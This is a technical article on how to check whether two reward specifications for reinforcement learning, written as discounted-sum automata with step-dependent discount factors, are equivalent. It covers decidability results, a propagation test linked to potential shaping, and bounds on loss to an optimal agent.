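# Checking whether two reward specifications with action-dependent discounting are equivalent

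## Reward specifications as automata, and three meanings of "the same preferences"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and a reward function is the rule that sets this number. Most reward functions are used with discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives, with the reduction compounding at every step. Together, the reward function and the discounting determine how much each behaviour is worth, and therefore which behaviour training reinforces.

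Reward design often involves more than one person. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe it as joint work between a domain expert, who knows the task but typically not the algorithms, and a practitioner, who turns the expert's wishes into numbers. If two practitioners each write a reward function for the same warehouse robot, or one of them rewrites an old function to shorten it, someone has to confirm that the two versions reward the same behaviour. The common approach is to train the robot on a reward function and look at what it does. Muslimani and colleagues point out that this is expensive and can tie the reward function too closely to one algorithm or environment. This approach also checks only the behaviour that happens to occur.

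Alternatively, we can write both reward functions as finite automata (machines with finitely many states) and use an algorithm to compare them on every possible course of behaviour. Whether such an algorithm exists depends mostly on how the two automata discount rewards.

### Trajectories, rewards and discount factors

A trajectory is a sequence of steps, finite if the episode ends and infinite if the task goes on indefinitely. Each step is an action, or an action together with the observation that follows it, and the set of possible steps is finite. Automata theorists call a step a letter and a trajectory a word.

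Reinforcement learning usually discounts by multiplying. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the total (the "return") is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Much of the automata literature instead divides by a number λ = 1/γ, which is greater than 1. The totals are identical, with γ = 1/2 becoming λ = 2 and γ = 0.99 becoming λ = 100/99. Dividing is convenient because many of the theorems require λ to be a whole number of at least 2, known as an integral discount factor. This restricts γ to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which excludes every value above 1/2, including 0.99. The symbols vary between papers, and Boker and Henzinger (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, write λ for the number below 1.

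Nothing forces the factor to stay constant. Boker and Hefetz (2025), in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, give the example of monthly income under an interest rate that can change every month: $100 earned in month n is worth $100/(λ₁λ₂…λₙ₋₁) in today's money, where each λ is the factor for one month. For a robot, one action may take a second and another a minute, and it is natural to let the slow action discount the future more heavily. If step i pays the reward wᵢ and has the discount factor λᵢ, counting from zero, the value of the whole sequence is

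w₀ + w₁/λ₀ + w₂/(λ₀λ₁) + w₃/(λ₀λ₁λ₂) + …

The first reward counts in full. The factor of a step affects only the rewards that come after it.

### The automaton

A discounted-sum automaton has finitely many states, at least one of them initial, and transitions between them. Each transition has a letter, a reward (called a "weight" in the literature) and a discount factor. The automaton starts in an initial state and reads the trajectory one letter at a time, each time following a transition labelled with that letter. The resulting path is called a run, and the formula above gives its value.

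The automaton's states serve as memory, so the reward for opening a door can depend on whether the robot picked up a key twenty steps earlier. An ordinary reward function, which depends on the current environment state, the action and the next environment state, is a special case in which the automaton stores only the current environment state.

Boker and Hefetz illustrate the formula with a small automaton and the trajectory a, a, b. On the first a, the run stays in its initial state, with reward 1 and factor 3. On the second a it moves to another state, with reward 1/2 and factor 2. The final b pays 2. The value of the run is

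1 + (1/2)/3 + 2/(3·2) = 1 + 1/6 + 2/6 = 3/2.

The last transition has a discount factor too, but no reward follows it, so any factor would give the same answer.

In this automaton, the first a could also have led straight to the other state, with factor 2 instead of 3. An automaton with such choices is nondeterministic and may have many runs on a single trajectory, in which case the trajectory's value is the lowest value among those runs. A deterministic automaton has one initial state and at most one transition for each state and letter. If it cannot get stuck, as Boker and Hefetz assume throughout, it has exactly one run on each trajectory.

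The most natural use of a nondeterministic reward specification is to represent ambiguity. Suppose a robot stops in a corridor, and the written rules leave it unclear whether it gave way to a pedestrian or blocked the corridor. Each reading of the event is a run, and the trajectory gets the score of the least favourable reading. Which reading that is can depend on what happens later. Suppose giving way always has a total reward of 0, while blocking has a reward of −1 but reversing immediately afterwards earns 4 as a correction, with λ = 2. If the robot stops and then reverses, giving way is worth 0 and blocking is worth −1 + 4/2 = 1, so the score is 0. If it stops and then waits, with no reward for waiting, the two readings are worth 0 and −1, so the score is −1. Nondeterministic specifications are harder to compare because the least favourable reading can't be identified when the robot stops.

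Taking the lowest value is more intuitive when the weights are penalties and the automaton looks for the run with the smallest total. With rewards, it means scoring a trajectory by its least favourable run. A designer who prefers the most favourable run can reverse the sign of every reward, since the highest of several numbers is minus the lowest of their negatives. Two automata are equivalent under the highest-value rule exactly when their sign-reversed versions are equivalent under the lowest-value rule. In a middle case, which Boker and Henzinger call a functional automaton, a trajectory may have several runs, but they all have the same value, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the score.

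### Discount rules

A discount rule is a function that maps the trajectory up to and including a step to that step's discount factor. Boker and Hefetz call it a choice function and allow only whole-number factors. One simple rule depends only on the last action, for instance with a factor of 3 after a and 2 after b. On the trajectory a, b, b, the factors are then 3, 2 and 2, so the next reward is divided by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Another rule depends only on the step number, with a factor of 2 at odd steps and 3 at even steps.

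In general, no choice of rewards can imitate these rules with a single constant factor. Boker and Hefetz construct an automaton with factor 2 for a and factor 3 for b. It gives the value 1/2ⁿ to the trajectory with n a's followed by b forever, and 1/3ⁿ to the trajectory with n b's followed by a forever. Suppose an automaton with one whole-number factor λ gave the same values. Such an automaton always has a deterministic equivalent, so assume it is deterministic. It has finitely many states, so as it reads a's it must return to a state it has already visited, after some number of steps j. Each further trip around this loop changes the trajectory's value by 1/λʲ of the previous change. But the required values are powers of 1/2, so each change must be 1/2ʲ of the previous one, and λ must be 2. The same argument with b's gives λ = 3, which is a contradiction. For an automaton whose factor alternates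 between 2 and 3 from one step to the next, they derive λ = √6, which is not a whole number.

But there are rules that no finite automaton can follow. For example, a factor equal to the length of the trajectory so far requires infinitely many different factors, and an automaton has only finitely many transitions to carry them. Even some rules with only two factors are impossible. An automaton that followed the rule "2 if the trajectory so far encodes a computer program that eventually halts, and 3 otherwise" would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. Boker and Hefetz prove that the usable rules are exactly those that a transducer, a finite deterministic machine that outputs a number at every step, can produce. Two designers could therefore agree on a small machine for the discounting first, then write their rewards separately.

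Different runs of a nondeterministic specification might discount the same steps differently. An automaton is prefix-dependent (or "tidy") if its factors are whole numbers and all its runs on the same beginning of a trajectory have the same factors. In the corridor example, the readings may give different rewards for stopping but must apply the same discount to the future after it. Every deterministic automaton with whole-number factors is tidy because it has only one run on each trajectory. The automaton behind the 3/2 calculation is not tidy, since the first a can have factor 3 or factor 2.

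### What it means to be the same

Let A(w) and B(w) be the values that two specifications give to a trajectory w. The strictest notion of sameness is equivalence, which means that A(w) = B(w) for every w.

Whether two automata agree on "every" trajectory can depend on whether finite trajectories count. Let A give a reward of 1 at every step with λ = 2, and let B give 2 at the first step and nothing afterwards. Both give a total of 2 on every infinite trajectory. After three steps, however, A's total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75, while B's is 2. An agent that can end the episode therefore has a reason to continue under A but not under B. Boker and Hefetz show that the converse problem cannot arise, since two automata that agree on all finite trajectories also agree on all infinite ones. The tail of a discounted sum becomes negligible, so any gap between two infinite totals would also appear on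 some long finite prefix. For example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and factors of at least 2, everything after the tenth step changes the total by at most 1/512.

Exact equality is arguably stricter than most people need, since an agent's behaviour depends on which outcomes it prefers to others. There are two ways to make this precise. Two specifications have the same ranking if they put every pair of trajectories in the same order: A(w) ≤ A(v) exactly when B(w) ≤ B(v). They have the same lottery preferences if they put all probability distributions over trajectories in the same order by expected value. Lottery preferences are the relevant notion whenever the environment or the agent's choices involve chance, because the agent then chooses between distributions rather than individual trajectories.

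A driving example from Muslimani and colleagues shows that two reward specifications can rank trajectories the same way but rank gambles over them differently. A safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4, so it beats staying parked. If a crash is worth −200 instead, the ranking of the three trajectories stays the same, but the gamble is worth 9 − 20 = −11, so staying parked is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about learning rewards from human comparisons. Error-free comparisons between trajectories reveal only their order, which is not enough information when the environment is random.

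Equivalence implies both weaker notions. If A(w) and B(w) are the same number for every w, then every comparison between two trajectories, or between two expected values, has the same result. Skalse and colleagues state the general principle that if a change to the reward function leaves some object unchanged, it also leaves unchanged everything that can be computed from that object. Rankings and lottery preferences can both be computed from the values. Having the same lottery preferences also implies having the same ranking, since a single trajectory is a lottery with one certain outcome.

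None of these implications can be reversed. The driving example shows that the same ranking does not guarantee the same lottery preferences, let alone equivalence. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the lottery preferences.

It is possible to say exactly how much freedom lottery preferences leave. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contains a short proof for an agent's policies and mixtures of them, and it carries over to lotteries. If A and B order all lotteries alike, then the expected value under A is some strictly increasing function f of the expected value under B. Take two lotteries with expected values s and t under B, and mix them with probabilities p and 1 − p. Expected values mix in the same proportions under both specifications, so

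f(ps + (1 − p)t) = p·f(s) + (1 − p)·f(t).

A strictly increasing function with this property is a straight line, so A(w) = c·B(w) + d for every trajectory, with c positive. Two specifications with the same lottery preferences therefore differ only in their unit and zero point. For ordinary reward functions in a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues identify which edits preserve lottery preferences: multiplying by a positive constant, changing rewards on steps that can never occur, and potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one (with equal potentials for all initial states).

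Containment is also useful for algorithms, although it is not a kind of sameness. A is contained in B if A(w) ≥ B(w) for every trajectory w, and strictly contained if A(w) > B(w) for every w. Boker and Hefetz choose this direction because they think of a low value as acceptance, so the specification with higher values accepts less. Two specifications are equivalent exactly when each is contained in the other, but we can't tell from containment in one direction whether they have the same preferences. For example, suppose the first action alone determines a trajectory's value, with A assigning 3 to a and 2 to b, and B assigning 0 to a and 1 to b. Then A is above B on every trajectory, yet a is the better choice under A and the worse one under B. Since the rankings differ, the lottery preferences must differ too.

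### Which cases an algorithm can settle

A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer for every input after finitely many steps, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, which is usually manageable. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, although the running time may grow exponentially. The hardest problems in this class are called PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Here, the size of an automaton is the larger of its number of transitions and the number of binary digits in its largest weight or factor.

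Most of the answers in the table come from Boker and Hefetz. The results for two different constant factors come from their earlier paper, *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023), and the functional case draws on Boker and Henzinger. The open case is closely related to the target discounted-sum problem, which asks whether some infinite sequence of numbers from a given finite list has a discounted sum of exactly a target t. In September 2026, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues solved a probabilistic version in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* and described the original as still open.

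| Specifications | Discounting | Can an algorithm check equivalence? |
|---|---|---|
| Both deterministic | The same discount rule | Yes, in polynomial time |
| At least one nondeterministic | The same prefix-dependent rule, whole-number factors | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| At least one nondeterministic | Whole-number factors that may differ between runs on the same prefix | No, undecidable |
| Deterministic or nondeterministic | A constant whole-number factor for each, possibly different | Yes |
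| One deterministic, one nondeterministic | A constant factor for each, possibly different and not whole | Yes |
| Both functional | The same constant factor, whole or not | Yes, in polynomial time on finite trajectories |
| Both nondeterministic | The same constant factor, not whole (such as 100/99) | Open |

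## Two deterministic specifications with the same discount rule

Two deterministic specifications that share a discount rule are the easiest pair to compare, because each has a single run to consider and both divide the reward at a given step by the same number. If dᵢ is A's reward at step i minus B's, then

A(w) − B(w) = d₀ + d₁/λ₀ + d₂/(λ₀λ₁) + …

The difference between the two values is therefore also a discounted sum, and A and B are equivalent exactly when this sum is 0 on every trajectory.

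### Subtracting one specification from the other

Boker and Hefetz use this fact to decide equivalence and containment in polynomial time. Their algorithm first builds a product automaton, which runs A and B side by side. Each product state pairs a state of A with a state of B, and on each letter both move as they would on their own. The product's reward is A's reward minus B's, and its discount factor is the one that A and B share. Only pairs reachable from the initial pair matter.

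A and B have the same discount rule exactly when their discount factors match on every reachable transition of the product.

If A has 20 states and B has 30, the product has at most 600 states, and with ten letters it has at most 6,000 transitions. In their proof, Boker and Hefetz describe the subtraction as taking linear time, but elsewhere in the paper they give quadratic growth for the product construction, which fits this count better. The size is polynomial either way. Subtraction takes this little computation only because B is deterministic. If B took the lowest value among several runs, −B would take the highest, and B would first have to be converted to a deterministic form, which can make it exponentially larger.

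The next step is to ignore the letters, which leaves a graph with a reward and a discount factor on every edge. In a one-player discounted payoff game on this graph, the player moves a token along the edges forever, trying to make the discounted total as small as possible. If the smallest possible total from the initial pair is below 0, then A(w) < B(w) for some trajectory w, so A is not contained in B. If it is 0 or more, A is contained in B. Solving the game again with the sign of every reward reversed shows whether B is contained in A. The two specifications are equivalent if both containments hold.

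Andersson (2006), in *Improved Combinatorial Algorithms for Discounted Payoff Games*, solved this game with a linear program, which means maximising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Let xᵢ be the smallest total the player can get starting from state i. The player could always take a particular edge first and play optimally afterwards, so an edge from i to j with reward d and factor λ gives the inequality

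xᵢ ≤ d + xⱼ/λ.

Many sets of numbers satisfy all these inequalities. For example, every xᵢ can be the same very low number. But one solution is at least as large as every other at every state, and Andersson shows that it consists of the true smallest totals. Maximising the sum of the xᵢ finds this solution. For n states and m edges, the algorithm needs on the order of mn² log m arithmetic operations, even if every edge has its own discount factor. This count doesn't depend on how large the rewards are or how close the discount factors are to 1.

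Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, proved that the simplex method also solves this problem in polynomial time. Their bound is much weaker, on the order of n⁵m³ log² n iterations when each action has its own discount factor. The advantage of simplex is that it applies to any linear program, whereas Andersson's algorithm is specialised to inequalities of this form.

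Boker and Hefetz note that, on infinite trajectories, their results for deterministic specifications hold for any rational factors above 1, not only whole numbers. The results therefore cover two deterministic specifications with γ = 0.99, although that value causes serious problems for nondeterministic ones.

For finite trajectories, we add an edge to the game from every state to a new state where all rewards are 0 forever, so that the player can stop at any point. This is enough to decide equivalence and ordinary containment, again for any rational factors, but not strict containment, where A must be above B on every finite trajectory. For example, suppose λ = 2 and the difference in rewards is 1 at the first step and −1 at every later step. The running difference is then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A is above B on every finite trajectory, but the smallest total in the infinite game is 0, just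 as it would be if A and B tied on some finite trajectory.

When the discount factors are whole numbers, Boker and Hefetz separate these two situations by multiplying the difference after each prefix by the product of the discount factors so far. In the example, the result is always 2, so it never reaches 0. In general, the rescaled differences are all multiples of one fixed fraction, so they can't approach 0 without reaching it. A second linear program finds the smallest rescaled difference. With a factor such as 3/2, the fractions can become finer at every step, so this argument fails.

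### A simpler test for equality

Equality alone doesn't require solving a game. The following test is a derivation from the definitions, not a result from Boker and Hefetz.

Suppose A and B agree on every infinite trajectory. After some prefix, A may be ahead of B or behind it, and the rest of the trajectory must cancel the difference exactly. Let c(s) be the amount by which A's remaining rewards must exceed B's once the product has reached state s, measured from that point on. At the initial state, c is 0. If the next transition has reward difference d, it leaves c(s) − d to make up. Everything after the transition is divided by λ, so the amount has to be λ times larger when measured from the next state s′:

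c(s′) = λ·(c(s) − d).

The test assigns the constant 0 to the initial state, then applies this rule along every reachable transition to compute the next state's constant. If any state receives two different constants, the test fails. If every reachable state receives only one, A and B are equal on all infinite trajectories.

Let u be a prefix that leads to state s, let C(u) = A(u) − B(u), and let ρ(u) be the product of the discount factors along u. We show by induction that the constant propagated to s along u is −ρ(u)·C(u). For the empty prefix, the constant and −ρ(u)·C(u) are both 0. One more transition changes C(u) to C(u) + d/ρ(u) and ρ(u) to λρ(u), so −ρ(u)·C(u) becomes λ·(−ρ(u)·C(u) − d), which is what the rule gives.

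**If A and B are equal, the test passes.** Let v be any infinite continuation from s, and let D(v) be the difference between A's and B's rewards along v, discounted from s onwards. Since the whole trajectory has difference 0,

C(u) + D(v)/ρ(u) = 0, so D(v) = −ρ(u)·C(u).

The right-hand side is the constant that u passes to s. The left-hand side depends on s and v, but not on how the product reached s. So every prefix that leads to s must pass it the same constant.

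**If the test passes, A and B are equal.** There are finitely many states, so some number M bounds the size of every constant. After n steps, the difference between A and B is −c(s)/ρ(u). Its size is at most M/λⁿ, where λ is now the smallest factor in the product. This bound shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the infinite totals are equal.

The proof works for any discount factors above 1, including non-integers. The test handles each transition once, so for the product with 600 states it needs at most 6,000 updates and comparisons. Andersson's bound for the game on the same graph is about 27 billion operations, ignoring constant factors, although a worst-case bound is a poor guide to typical running times.

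A failed test also provides a counterexample. If prefixes u and u′ reach s with different constants, no continuation v can cancel both differences, so A and B disagree on uv or u′v. The designers can pick any v and check both trajectories.

By the same formula, the difference after a finite prefix u that leads to s is −c(s)/ρ(u), so A and B agree on all finite trajectories only if every constant is 0. Every reward difference is then 0 too. Two deterministic specifications with the same discount rule are therefore equivalent on finite trajectories only if they give identical rewards at every reachable step.

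### The constants are a shaping potential

The propagation rule can be rearranged to d = c(s) − c(s′)/λ. Since d is A's reward minus B's,

B's reward = A's reward + c(s′)/λ − c(s).

This is potential shaping, with c as the potential. (If we had subtracted A from B instead, the constants would have the opposite sign.) The only change from the usual formula is that each step uses its own discount factor. The sum still collapses in the same way. Step i adds c(sᵢ₊₁)/λᵢ − c(sᵢ), divided by all the earlier factors, so the positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next one. After n steps, what remains is

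c(sₙ)/(λ₀λ₁…λₙ₋₁) − c(s₀).

The second term is 0 because the initial state's constant is 0, and the first term goes to 0 as n grows. So A and B are equal on infinite trajectories exactly when B is A plus potential shaping with potential 0 at the initial state. For ordinary reward functions with a fixed γ, this corresponds to Skalse and colleagues' theorem on what the return function determines. Their proof likewise shows that the remaining difference depends only on the current state.

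The potential is a function of the product state, so it can depend on anything that A or B remembers, not only on the environment's current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar extension for a fixed discount factor, letting potentials depend on the whole history of visited states, and shows that the best action stays the same.

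In physics, a force comes from a potential if the work done between two points is the same along every path. The propagation test checks for a similar property by looking for two paths to the same state that give different results. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) develops this connection formally for reward functions, with potential shaping as the gradient of a potential function and a discounted line integral.

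*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. Individual steps around a cycle can have positive shaping rewards, but the discounted sum of shaping rewards is the same boundary term for every policy (a rule for choosing actions), so an agent gains nothing by looping.

### An example with two actions

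Suppose there are two actions, a with discount factor 2 and b with discount factor 3. The first specification always pays 1 for a and 0 for b. The second remembers the last action, and comes from the first by shaping with a potential of 6 after a and 0 otherwise:

| State of the second specification | Potential | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| After a | 6 | −2 | −6 |
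| After b | 0 | 4 | 0 |

For instance, the reward for a at the start is 1 + 6/2 − 0 = 4, and the reward for b after a is 0 + 0/3 − 6 = −6. Someone who saw only this table could easily conclude that the second specification discourages repeating a.

The propagation test recovers the potentials from the rewards alone. At the start, the difference for a is 1 − 4 = −3, so the state after a receives 2 × (0 + 3) = 6. The difference for b is 0, so the state after b receives 0. The other four transitions need checking:

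- After a, another a has difference 1 − (−2) = 3 and passes on 2 × (6 − 3) = 6.
- After a, b has difference 0 − (−6) = 6 and passes on 3 × (6 − 6) = 0.
- After b, both actions have the same differences as at the start, so they pass on 6 and 0 again.

No state receives two constants, so the specifications are equal on every infinite trajectory. Three trajectories confirm this:

| Trajectory | First specification | Second specification |
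|---|---|---|
| a a a … | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 | 4 − 2/2 − 2/4 − 2/8 − … = 2 |
| a b b b … | 1 | 4 − 6/2 = 1 |
| a b a b … | 1 + 1/6 + 1/36 + … = 6/5 | (4 − 6/2) × (1 + 1/6 + 1/36 + …) = 6/5 |

In the last row, each round of a and b divides later rewards by 2 × 3 = 6.

### Episodes that end

The two specifications disagree if the agent can end the episode. The trajectory a is worth 1 under the first and 4 under the second. The trajectory a, a is worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 under the first and 4 − 2/2 = 3 under the second. A second step therefore raises the value under the first specification but lowers it under the second. Under the second, an agent that can stop does best by taking a once and then stopping, since no infinite trajectory is worth more than 2.

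*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that shaping adds a potential at one step and subtracts it at the next, so the potential is never subtracted if the episode ends in between. After the single action a, the second specification has added 6/2 = 3 and not yet subtracted it, which is the gap between 1 and 4.

The standard remedy is to give every terminal state a potential of 0. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this is the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. In the example, we can add an action "end", after which all rewards are 0. If the second specification gives a reward of −6 for ending right after a, then a followed by "end" is worth 4 − 6/2 = 1, and a, a followed by "end" is worth 4 − 2/2 − 6/4 = 1.5. Both values now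 match the first specification.

With an explicit "end" action, the propagation test also covers finished episodes, because each becomes an infinite trajectory. Suppose "end" has factor 2 and both specifications pay 0 for it. The test assigns the terminal state 2 × 0 = 0 from the start and 2 × 6 = 12 from the state after a. These values differ, so the test correctly fails. With the charge of 6, the test assigns the terminal state 0 from every state and passes.

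If a time limit cuts episodes off, the size of the leftover potential depends on the discounting. After 20 steps of a, it is 6/2²⁰, or about 0.000006. With γ = 0.99 and a cutoff after 100 steps, a final potential of 6 would leave about 2.2, and that could easily change which trajectory is better.

### When the test fails

A failed test shows only that some trajectory has two different values, and the difference may be too small to matter. Solving the discounted game twice, once to minimize A(w) − B(w) and once to maximize it, gives the largest gap ε between A(w) and B(w) in either direction. Andersson's algorithm solves both problems, since reversing the signs of the rewards turns one into the other. The player has an optimal strategy that always makes the same choice at the same state, so some trajectory with the largest gap consists of a short path into a loop. The designers can read this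 trajectory to see where their specifications diverge.

It follows that any two trajectories more than 2ε apart under A have the same order under B. If A(w) − A(v) > 2ε, then

B(w) − B(v) ≥ (A(w) − ε) − (A(v) + ε) > 0.

The same is true of expected values, because an average of gaps no larger than ε is itself no larger than ε. This gives a guarantee for trained agents. Write A(π) for the expected value of policy π under A. Let π be optimal for A and π* be optimal for B in the same environment. Then

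B(π) ≥ A(π) − ε ≥ A(π*) − ε ≥ B(π*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because π is optimal for A. So an agent optimal for one specification loses at most 2ε under the other, however random the environment is.

Suppose the second specification from the example mistakenly has −5 instead of −6 for b after a. The state after b then receives 3 × (6 − 5) = 3 from the state after a, but 0 from the start, so the test fails. The mistake adds a bonus of 1 whenever b follows a. An agent collects the largest total bonus by alternating between the two actions. Let x be the largest bonus still available after a, and y the largest after b. Then x = 1 + y/3 and y = x/2, so x = 6/5 and y = 3/5. The start is equivalent to the state after b, so ε = 3/5.

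Trajectories whose values differ by more than 6/5 therefore keep their order, but closer ones may not. For example, under the first specification, a, a, b, b, b, … is worth 1.5 and a, b, a, b, … is worth 1.2. With the mistake, they are worth 1.75 and 1.8, so their order reverses. The best trajectory is still a, a, a, …, which is worth 2 under both specifications, so an optimal agent loses nothing in this case.

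The bound of 2ε is often larger than necessary, since a constant difference between A and B doesn't affect any choice. If A(w) − B(w) always lies between m and M, the same argument limits the loss to M − m, which is never more than 2ε. In the example, the mistaken specification is higher by between 0 and 3/5, so the loss can't exceed 3/5. If B(w) = A(w) + 5 for every trajectory w, ε is 5 but the new bound is 0.

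The specifications can also disagree greatly late in an episode even when ε is small, because ε is measured from the start. Suppose λ = 2 and only one specification has a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, which can happen only after 20 steps. The penalty adds only 1000/2²⁰, or about 0.001, to the total. The guarantee is correct, but an agent trained on the other specification may have no reason to avoid the collision. The linear program gives the smallest and largest differences from every state, not just the first, so M − m at each reachable state shows how much an agent could lose from that state onwards.

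### Leaving out impossible trajectories

So far, every sequence of letters has counted as a trajectory, including sequences that can never occur. For example, a robot can't unload a box it never picked up, so it doesn't matter if two specifications disagree about the reward for doing so. Skalse and colleagues call a transition possible if it has positive probability in the environment, and reachable if it lies on some possible trajectory from an initial state.

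To restrict the test to what an environment allows, we can add the environment to the product. Each state becomes a triple consisting of an environment state, a state of A and a state of B, and we keep only the transitions that the environment allows. All initial environment states start with the constant 0, and the propagation rule is the same as before. Both halves of the proof still hold as long as every reachable triple has a next step, which we can ensure by letting terminal states loop forever with reward 0. The game for ε works on the same graph, and its answer cannot be larger than before.

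If the environment in the example with the mistake never allows b after a, the faulty transition disappears, no state receives a second constant, and the two specifications are equal on every trajectory that can occur.

The triple must include the environment state because the way a difference cancels can depend on it. Suppose the first action is x or y, and the environment then allows only a after x and only b after y. All discount factors are 2, and each specification has one state. A's reward minus B's is −1 for x, 1 for a, and 0 for y and b. The total discounted difference is −1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 0 if the first action is x, and 0 if it is y. The unrestricted test fails because the single product state receives the constant 2 after x and 0 after y. The restricted test passes because these constants belong to different triples.

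The restricted test requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the environment is too large or its details are uncertain, a simpler model is safe to use if it includes every possible transition, even if it also includes some impossible ones. Specifications that agree on all of the model's trajectories also agree on the real ones, although the test may fail because of a trajectory that can't happen. A model that leaves out rare events is riskier, because the specifications may disagree on those events.

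Ignoring probabilities also makes the test stricter than some uses require. Suppose an action flips a fair coin, and A gives a reward of 1 for heads and −1 for tails, while B gives 0 for both. A and B fail the test because individual trajectories have different values, but every policy has the same expected value under both. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. Whether a change qualifies depends on the exact probabilities. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the flip would have an expected reward of 0.2 under A and 0 under B.

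## Ambiguous specifications with a shared prefix-dependent discount rule

The run with the lowest value in an ambiguous specification can change as the trajectory continues, so a comparison has to track every run that could still become the lowest. Boker and Hefetz show that finitely many numbers are enough to track these runs if all runs discount each step by the same whole-number factor. Their procedure turns the ambiguous specification into a deterministic one with the same values. The deterministic version can be exponentially larger, so this case requires much more computation than the polynomial one.

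### Checking that all runs discount alike

An automaton with whole-number factors is tidy if it has a discount rule θ such that, for every non-empty prefix u, every run on u ends with a transition whose factor is θ(u). Since this also holds for every shorter prefix, all runs on u have the same product of factors, ρ(u).

To test for tidiness, Boker and Hefetz run the automaton alongside a copy of itself and track the pairs of states that two runs can reach on the same prefix. The automaton is tidy if, for every such pair, all transitions from the two states on the same letter have the same factor, and not tidy otherwise. The time grows with the square of the automaton's size, so 1,000 transitions require at most a million comparisons.

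Two transitions can have the same letter and different factors without breaking tidiness, as long as no single prefix leads to both.

The same test shows whether two specifications share a discount rule. We put them side by side as a single automaton, their union, which can start in an initial state of either. The union is tidy exactly when both specifications are tidy and have the same rule.

### Replacing several runs with one

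The robot that stops in a corridor shows how the conversion works. As before, λ = 2, "giving way" always earns 0, and "blocking" earns −1 for the stop and 4 for reversing immediately afterwards.

After the stop, the "blocking" reading has the lowest total, −1, and the "giving way" reading's total is 1 higher. Since later rewards count half, "blocking" would need 2 more reward than "giving way" from here on to equalize the totals. We call this difference of 2 the gap of the "giving way" reading.

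If the robot now reverses, "blocking" gets 4 and "giving way" gets 0 plus its gap of 2, so the lower is 2. If the robot waits instead, "blocking" gets 0 and remains the lowest. A deterministic specification can therefore give −1 for stopping, then 2 for reversing or 0 for waiting. The totals are −1 + 2/2 = 0 for reversing and −1 for waiting, which match the original scores. The deterministic version also gives a reward at every step, so an agent can train on it without waiting for the ambiguity to resolve.

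In general, let cost(q, u) be the lowest value of any run on u that ends in state q. The gap of q is

gap(q, u) = ρ(u)·(cost(q, u) − A(u)).

At least one state always has gap 0, and a state that no run reaches has gap ∞. Each state of the deterministic automaton is a list with one gap for each state of A. At the start, A's initial states have gap 0 and the others have gap ∞. To process a letter with factor λ:

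1. For each state q, add the gap of each possible previous state to the weight of its transition to q, and let c(q) be the lowest result.
2. Let m be the lowest of all the c(q). This is the deterministic automaton's reward for the step.
3. Set the new gap of q to λ·(c(q) − m).
4. If a gap is larger than 2T, where T is the largest difference between any two weights in A, replace it with ∞.

The rewards are correct because the lowest total rises by exactly m/ρ(u) when the automaton reads the letter. Step 3 relies on tidiness, which gives all runs the same factor, so a single multiplication updates the distance between any two of them. If one run divided its later rewards by 2 and another by 3, those rewards would be on different scales, and one number could not describe the distance between the runs.

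*Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (Boker and Henzinger, 2014) introduced this construction for a single constant discount factor. The older method for automata without discounting stores the plain difference between two totals, and it may never finish because later rewards can make up any difference. Discounting limits how much later rewards can make up.

### Why there are finitely many gaps

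Take two runs that read the same letters from some point on. Their weights differ by at most T at each step, and every factor is at least 2, so from that point on their totals differ by at most

T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T.

The reward m is at most the weight of some transition from a state with gap 0, so adding a weight and subtracting m lowers a gap by at most T. A gap g above 2T is then followed by a gap of at least λ(g − T), which is more than 2(2T − T) = 2T. A run with a gap above 2T therefore stays above 2T and can never become the lowest again, so it is safe to forget its gap.

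The list is finite because every finite gap is at most 2T and a multiple of 1/d, where d is a common denominator of all the weights. The gaps are multiples of 1/d because they start at 0 and the procedure only adds and subtracts weights and multiplies by whole numbers. This allows 2Td + 1 finite values, plus ∞, so if A has n states, the deterministic automaton has at most (2Td + 2)ⁿ states. With a factor like 3/2, this argument fails and the procedure may never end.

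### An example with two states

Boker and Hefetz illustrate the procedure with an automaton that has one letter, a, with factor 2. From the initial state q₁, a either stays in q₁ with weight 4 or moves to q₂ with weight 5. In q₂, a always has weight 1. Runs differ in when they move to q₂, which adds 1 to the weight of that step but lowers the weight of each later step.

The weights range from 1 to 5, so T = 4 and the cut-off is 8. The gaps of q₁ and q₂ start at (0, ∞).

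- After the first a, c(q₁) = 4 and c(q₂) = 5. The reward is 4 and the new gaps are (0, 2).
- After the second a, c(q₁) = 4. There are two ways to be in q₂: moving now costs 5, while having moved earlier costs 2 + 1 = 3. The reward is 3 and the new gaps are (2, 0).
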